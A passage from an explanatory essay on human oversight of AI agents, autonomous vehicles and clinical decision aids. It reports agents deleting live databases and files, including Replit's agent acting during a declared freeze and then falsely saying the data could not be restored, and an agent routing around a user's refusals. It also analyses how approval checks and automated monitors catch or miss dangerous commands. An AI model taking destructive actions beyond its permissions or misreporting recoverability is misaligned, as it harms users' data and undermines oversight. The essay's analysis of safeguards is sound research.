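The data survived because Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Crane did not know that these backups could help him, and Railway's own staff seem to have thought such deletions were final. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. An action can therefore be reversible even when everyone involved thinks it isn't, but a company can hardly plan on that.

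### The missing delay

Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume in its web dashboard 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always worked this way and that customers' automated scripts relied on it. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups.

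With that delay, the agent's speed would hardly have mattered, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and would have had nearly two days left to cancel the deletion. A delay also lets the agent keep working without waiting for anyone, though storing unwanted data costs money.

Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds. A person could have prevented the deletion only if Railway or Cursor had held the command and asked for approval. Even then, much would have depended on what the reviewer saw. "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" means little to most people. If the agent had added a description, it would probably have called this a staging volume, and a reviewer who trusted that description would have approved the deletion. A reviewer would have been much less likely to approve it by mistake if Railway had stated that the volume held a live database and its only recent backups.

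Railway and Crane disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, and that this token had the widest access available. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. On either account, the token had excessive permissions, because it was meant for web addresses but could delete a database.

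The agent's reasoning is much less well documented than the command and the token. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model answers such a question by generating new text that fits the conversation, so this explanation, which news reports called a confession, is not a log of how the agent arrived at the command. The explanation is still plausible, because the agent was working on the staging environment at the time.

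The record therefore supports three causes: a wrong guess, excessive permissions and a poorly designed deletion command. None of the people involved has offered evidence that a learned correlation contributed. The model may have learned from its training data that deleting and rebuilding a volume usually fixes this sort of problem. That would be a spurious correlation, because doing so is reasonable in a test environment but disastrous in a live one.

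### Replit and the instruction to ask first

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent made by Replit, a company whose service lets people build programs by describing them. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to do anything more without his approval. On the ninth day of the trial, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

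The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and restored it. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the database for good, so people handling such incidents should check the recovery options themselves.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones and add a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without it making any. Both remedies suggest that the causes were poor design and excessive permission. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty, is no better as evidence than the PocketOS confession. Again, nothing in the record shows a learned correlation.

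Lemkin was working with the agent at the time and had said clearly that he wanted to approve its actions. He could easily have refused this one if the software had paused for his approval. His review requirement was only an instruction, and Replit gave him no way to enforce it.

Models usually follow an instruction to ask, which they receive as text along with the task. But a model that may be about to make a mistake has to recognise that the instruction applies. Instructions can also fail to cover a harmful action. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that stores the history of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so an agent could have done it while following this rule exactly.

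A technical block, by contrast, works even if the model misreads all its instructions. The agent sends its command to separate software, which detects that it is a deletion and holds it. The software then messages a person, for example by phone, and runs the command only after the person agrees.

This works only if the agent cannot give the approval itself. If Railway's API had responded to the deletion command with "Are you sure?" and accepted a second command as confirmation, an agent trying to finish its task could have sent the second command too. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the account's owner.

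A block also protects only the route it covers. Railway's 48-hour delay was a good block, but it applied to the dashboard and the agent used the API. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for AI agents that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's computer, and he says an agent using it cannot go rogue. The agent in this incident found its token in a file, so his claim would be true only if the computer held no older token that an agent could find.

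The simplest way to block an action is to withhold the permission for it. If the token could only have changed web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion without anyone having to review it. Withholding permission also avoids the risk that people who receive many approval requests start to agree out of habit.

### Deletions in the second half of 2026

Such incidents still happen with newer models. On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

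The cause is unclear. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has disclosed which version of Claude Baude used or how it had access to his files. Claude may have misread the instruction, or its file-handling tool may have been faulty. Claude had more permission than it needed, since renumbering one set of notes does not require permission to delete a syllabus.

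Baude could not have intervened from the restaurant. An approval request would have delayed the work until he returned, but he would probably have caught the error, because he would have seen the current term's syllabus on the list of files to delete. The PocketOS command contained no such obvious sign of a mistake.

In another case, from September, a human reviewer might have approved the action. A developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a copy of a project, but the agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files from the original in 103 seconds. Cross cautions that nobody has independently verified the account. Both Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* trace the deletion to directory junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another.

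Suppose the folder "copy" contains a junction called "images", which leads to the original images. A command to delete everything in "copy/images" appears to follow the developer's instruction but destroys the original files. A reviewer might well approve the command after seeing the word "copy". If the account is right, the deletion happened because the agent guessed wrong about where the files were and had permission to change the originals. Write protection on the original folder would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent or the reviewer believed.

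Most of these people got their files back. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes a developer who recovered only part of the data. Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups were incomplete. The report draws its main lesson from the unlimited access the developer had given the agent. As with PocketOS, the agent guessed wrong, and excessive permission made the guess dangerous. A person could have stopped the command only if something had held it back before it ran.

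### A test car with a human monitor

Investigators have much better evidence about vehicles, which record what their sensors detect and what their software does. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

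| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause |
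| 0.2 | The car began to slow and sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 | The employee took the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. Several design choices kept it from using this time. The software did not account for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system whenever its own software was driving.

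The record supports poor design as the cause. The NTSB describes the assumption about crossings as a gap in the system's design. The assumption looks like a bad correlation, since most people do cross there, but the NTSB does not say that a model learned it from data. The report also does not establish that the shifting classifications came from a shortcut.

The NTSB found that the employee had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the video from inside its cars to see whether drivers were paying attention.

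Under Uber's arrangement, the employee could only veto the car's actions, so her inattention removed the protection. If the car had needed her approval for each manoeuvre, it would have stopped when she didn't respond, but a car can't drive through a city that way. Approval suits the deletion of a database much better, because a deletion can usually wait an hour or two.

### Two robotaxis with nobody inside

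On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. It responded to some collisions by moving the car out of traffic, which is often sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, but in this case the woman was underneath the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after a similar collision.

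The cause was therefore a wrong classification and a design that let the car move before anyone had checked what it had hit. The recall report does not trace the classification to a pattern in training data. No one was in the car, and the pause before it moved again was far too short for a remote employee to look at the cameras and understand the situation. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to study the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and stopped to investigate. A rule that the car must stay still until a person has looked would have given a remote employee the same chance. Such a rule could create a different danger if the car had stopped on a railway crossing.

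A crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 was closer to a failure of prediction. A car approached an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep moving, but its driver stopped. The robotaxi braked hard and still hit the car. Nobody was hurt. Zoox investigated, and in May it recalled 270 vehicles to correct the software. It told NHTSA that the risk arose at speeds above 40 miles an hour, when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and then stopped.

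A model that predicts how cars move relies on how they have usually moved before, so it is reasonable to suspect a learned correlation here. The recall documents establish only that the prediction was wrong. Showing that a bad correlation caused the error would require testing the model's cues, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-rays. A passenger could not have intervened, because Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. Model review had a better chance of catching the error, since engineers could have tested the software beforehand on drivers who approach and then stop.

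### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The PocketOS incident, for example, shows that an agent with a stray token can delete a company's live database against its owner's wishes. A good report also gives the order of events, so readers can see where a delay or a narrower permission could have interrupted them.

First reports can get basic facts wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4, the broadcaster, then investigated and found that human error and a failed backup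 were to blame and that no AI was involved. Companies can also mislead investigators. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the woman. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Even a large collection of accurate reports would not show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security software vendor Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. If these and similar agents had taken a million risky actions, 188 failures would mean about one in every 5,300, and if they had taken a billion, one in 5.3 million. Nobody knows the number of actions, because people do not report successful ones, such as an agent deleting the right file. Crane's post reached more than 6.8 million views, but many failures go unreported, especially when a company can fix the damage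 quietly.

The same gap distorts the evidence about human monitors. When a test driver brakes in time, the NTSB has no death to investigate, and when an engineer refuses a bad deletion, there is no data loss to post about. Incident reports therefore mostly describe monitors who failed. The Tempe crash shows that having a person in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee safety, but not how many collisions Uber's other drivers prevented.

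It is also hard to tell from an incident report what human review would have changed. Engineers can test revised software on recorded sensor data, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Uber told the NTSB that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Engineers can't test a reviewer this way, because the reviewer would already know the outcome. Anyone who looks at the PocketOS command now, for example, knows what it did and would refuse it for that reason.

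Better estimates require records of ordinary operation as well as accidents. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how many miles they had driven and how often the test driver took over or the system handed back control. A hosting company could count the deletions its customers' agents request and the number that a person cancels during the 48 hours. Some of the cancelled deletions would have been safe, so someone would have to examine a sample of cancellations to see how many had prevented a real loss.

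## Experiments on people who review AI output

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, which incident reports cannot. Researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they can count how many of those a reviewer accepts.

### An AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 doctors and medical students 40 recordings of heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been right 96 percent of the time in earlier tests, but they had edited its advice to get steadily worse. The advice was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

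The participants' accuracy fell too, from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system was different, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed a change.

Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The accuracy of these unaided first answers did not fall significantly during the session. But in the last block, their final answers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the group that saw the AI's advice first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by then, so participants who switched to its answer always replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

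The forcing group had good evidence that something was wrong. A doctor who is right 80 percent of the time unaided would expect to disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. But participants seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to overestimate the system.

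Studies of human review use three different standards, and this experiment tested all of them:

| Standard | Result with the heart sounds |
|---|---|
| Person and AI together do better than the person alone | They did worse once the AI's reliability had fallen to 60 percent or less |
| Person and AI together do better than the AI alone | They did worse when the AI was 90 percent reliable, and better afterwards |
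| The person notices that the system has failed | 6 of 48 did so unprompted |

A hospital that compared the doctors only with the AI could conclude that review worked well in the later blocks, even though the doctors would have done better without it.

The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year students, although experience did not affect the results. Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. A real system might also fail more subtly. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. This mismatch could have made the sounds harder to judge, but the forcing group's first answers were about as accurate as before. The difference between the two groups in that block has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The experiment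 is therefore fair evidence that cognitive forcing did not help with this task, but weak evidence that it does harm.

### Wrong advice in single cases

Most experiments mix a few errors into otherwise correct advice. They test whether people catch a wrong answer, which is easier than working out that the whole system has failed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

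| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with correct advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the errors. The scale may exaggerate the practical effect, because a rating one step too high probably counts as wrong even if the patient would get the same care. The comparison also included no ratings made without advice, so it does not show whether the suggestions helped the radiologists overall.

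In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors trust a machine more than a colleague. They showed chest X-rays with advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

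Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this distrust did not stop them from following it. Asking doctors whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will catch its errors.

When given wrong advice on two cases, about 28 percent of the radiologists got both wrong, and another 28 percent got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible and the second critical. But if every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about 25 percent would fall into each group by luck alone, so the figures are weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead. Overall, radiologists overcame the wrong advice about half the time, and the other doctors did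 so about 38 percent of the time.

Language models give longer and more persuasive advice than the simple labels in these studies. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

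Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, physicians with flawed advice averaged about 28 points lower on those. No group worked without AI, so the trial measures the harm from errors but not whether ChatGPT's advice is better than none. The result is still discouraging for hospitals that hope to solve the problem with a training course.

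Doctors resisted wrong AI advice much better in a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, who tested an AI tool for skin disease on nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, the AI's written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong. The AI swayed medical students more easily than experienced doctors.

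The mammogram study also found that experience helps, though much less. A doctor who already knows what a condition looks like can use the explanation to check the AI, while a beginner may treat the explanation as evidence. An organisation that assigns checking to its junior employees will therefore probably catch fewer errors.

### Attempts to make reviewers more alert

Xu's team also varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own view. People, even physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. That supports cognitive forcing, whereas the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from it. The results may differ partly because Xu's concerns deference, which improves accuracy when the AI is right and reduces it when the AI is wrong. The doctors in the two studies also had different reasons for confidence. Reviewers who write down an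 answer can compare it with the AI's advice, but they still have to decide which to believe. A physician who knows a rash well may keep the first answer, while one unsure about a faint heart murmur may abandon it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried giving reviewers more information about the advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

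The physicians who saw the traffic-light ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Showing these ratings is one of the few measures that a randomized trial has found to work. However, the ratings are an automated check, so some of the gain may have come because the other models detected the errors and the ratings showed physicians where to look.

That would still be useful if the checking models do not make the same mistakes as the model they check. They could probably spot most errors that a researcher inserted into a sound answer. An error caused by a misleading pattern in the medical records that all the models learned from would be harder to spot, because the models might all rate the wrong answer green and give the physicians a new reason to trust it.

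### Reviewers facing a biased model

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came closest to testing whether reviewers can detect a bad correlation like those auditors found in X-ray models. According to MDedge's medical news report *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They did two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones.

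About half of the participants also saw explanations of what the AI had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

Without AI, the participants were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added or took away:

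| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations restored only about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The biased models lowered accuracy much more than a good model raised it. Based on the results without explanations, the advice would lower average accuracy if more than about one in five predictions came from a biased model.

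This study tests whether people do better with AI than alone, and whether reviewers notice a fault when the evidence is in front of them. Action review failed both tests when the models were biased. The participants were younger than average and a survey carries no risk to a patient, so clinicians in a hospital may look harder, but they also have less time. An engineer reviewing the model can see many explanations together. If the explanations highlight bone density on 300 of 400 X-rays from older patients, the pattern is much easier to recognise than in six unrelated cases.

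Explanations do not seem to add much even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with its predictions. Adding pictures that highlighted the areas behind each prediction raised it only to 88.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning by the model may not remove a bias either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases more accurately. Biased responses removed much of this gain, and further analysis by the models did not restore it.

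Doctors can also miss a false pattern even when they see the results of acting on it. Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues presented doctors with a made-up disease and an AI that sorted patients by their supposed sensitivity to a treatment. The AI's categories were meaningless. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that when the treatment worked moderately well for everyone, doctors judged it highly effective for patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In a second experiment, the treatment did nothing, and doctors still did not recognise the error.

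This mistake is easy to make. Suppose that 60 percent of patients recover with or without the drug, and that a doctor treats 90 of 100 "sensitive" patients. The doctor will see 54 treated patients recover, and only 6 of the 10 untreated ones. The recovery rates are the same, but 54 recoveries are much more striking than six. The doctor would have to compare the rates deliberately to see that the drug was useless, and the cancer centre in the radiotherapy example could not make that comparison.

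### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different measures, such as accuracy and prediction error, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of the results. The resulting measure is called Hedges' g, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

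| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, in experiments where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, in experiments where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose between fixed options, as reviewers do when they approve or reject an action. In tasks such as writing or drawing, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

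Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study that used the same screen layout and the same accuracy of AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with the AI's help on the birds because they and the AI made different mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 95 percent of the time, so a person who always knew which answer to believe could match that figure. The same calculation gives a maximum of 88 percent for the hotel reviews, but people were barely better than guessing at that task and could not tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

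The results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. They are also a poor guide to rare but catastrophic mistakes, for which a reviewer may still be worth having. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI gets better at more tasks, human reviewers probably reduce its performance more often.

Medical studies show the same split. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, nor did physicians with access outperform the model alone, which scored 16 points higher than physicians with only conventional resources. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies. The review found that AI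 generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The combination worked better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other.

Under good conditions, however, a person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 specialists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, with and without AI. The AI's advice influenced them more when it was right than when it was wrong, and with it they were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. They seem to have judged, case by case, how reliable they and the AI were.

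The strongest evidence from actual care comes from a randomized trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported by Gommers and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this could be chance. The trial did not compare radiologists using AI with AI reading alone, or test what the radiologists would do if the AI broke down.

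*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual experiments are unfair to people. It reports that in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis, a typical participant had about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with such feedback, and without it people would not learn when to trust the software.

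Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average effect was +0.12 when people received feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. The difference was larger in experiments that also explained the AI's output (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This suggests that explanations are useful mainly to people who can find out whether the AI was right. But the evidence is tentative, because the studies differed in other ways and none of them randomly assigned which participants received feedback.

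Many reviewers cannot get quick feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or late feedback makes learning harder. A hospital could partly make up for this by training reviewers on cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.

### Managers who overrule software

Reviewers also reject correct advice. Medical Economics reports that the distrust of algorithms Emanuel and his co-authors described appears in roughly 75 percent of studies on the subject. Business data are useful here because companies can measure how much money these overrides cost.

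*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that recruited for similar low-skilled service jobs, in which the typical worker left after about three months. The companies introduced an online test that sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, with green the most promising. Managers could see the colour but could still hire whom they liked. If a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, the researchers counted it as an exception.

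Workers hired after companies introduced the test stayed longer, so managers did better with the test than without it. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked, such as how well an applicant did in the interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. In the companies that measured hourly output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

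Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this study, which was not an experiment on overrides. They had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. Some managers may also have had unusually poor green applicants. The researchers made adjustments to limit these problems, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

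Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a randomized trial at an American retailer of car parts. The company's software recommended slow-selling parts to remove from each store's shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. For a year, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

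According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for parts new to the market. The software had little sales history for new parts, while buyers could ask suppliers what was selling. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are not new.

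*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mixture at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the paper's four authors worked. Software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace it with a larger one. A manager's discount applies in every country, even if shoppers in some of them would have paid more.

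The company ranked these overrides by the profit margin it expected from each, compared with the software's price. For 15 days it then blocked a random half of the overrides in the bottom part of the ranking, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Blocking them raised prices by 30 percent, reduced sales by 65 percent and increased profit by 237 percent. The profit increase is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have sold at a loss. Two weeks may also be too short to show the full cost of clothes left unsold at the end of the season.

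In a larger experiment with about 650,000 products, Zalando blocked all overrides, regardless of rank. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 percent and overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked ones appeared to raise it, although in this experiment that gain could have been chance. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should use the ranking to decide which overrides to accept.

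The experiments at Zalando and the car parts retailer test whether people improve on the software alone. They do not show what managers would have earned without the software, or whether they would have noticed if it broke down. Like the supervisor who knew about the leaking pump, the buyers helped when they had information that the software lacked. The number of overrides is a bad measure of review, because the car parts buyers overruled the software constantly and lost the company money most of the time.

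### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than pricing software does, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. They reject the agent's plans for whole tasks much more often, 39 percent of the time.

A reviewer can approve 97 percent of requests and still be careful. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. A developer may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as not wanting the feature it proposes. To learn whether reviewers read the requests, an experimenter has to plant a command they should refuse.

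Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks through an outside research company. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

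Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89.0 percent, and people caught only 6 that it had missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

This experiment tests whether people catch individual dangerous actions, and whether they do it better than an automated check. It is large and its result is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone whose company depends on a database may read a deletion command more carefully. A fair comparison would also count how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check each stopped, because a check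 could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

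User review can fail partly because the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 cases, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a developer who approves "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever that file contains, which the command does not show. These reports all concern problems, so they cannot show how often users refused a harmful command.

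According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing requests does not always work. After one participant refused several, the agent carried on by another route, and the participant could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. The study suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

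Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong. This approach is sensible when an agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, because the user has time to stop it and a delay does little harm, but it would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database.

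## Records of review required by law

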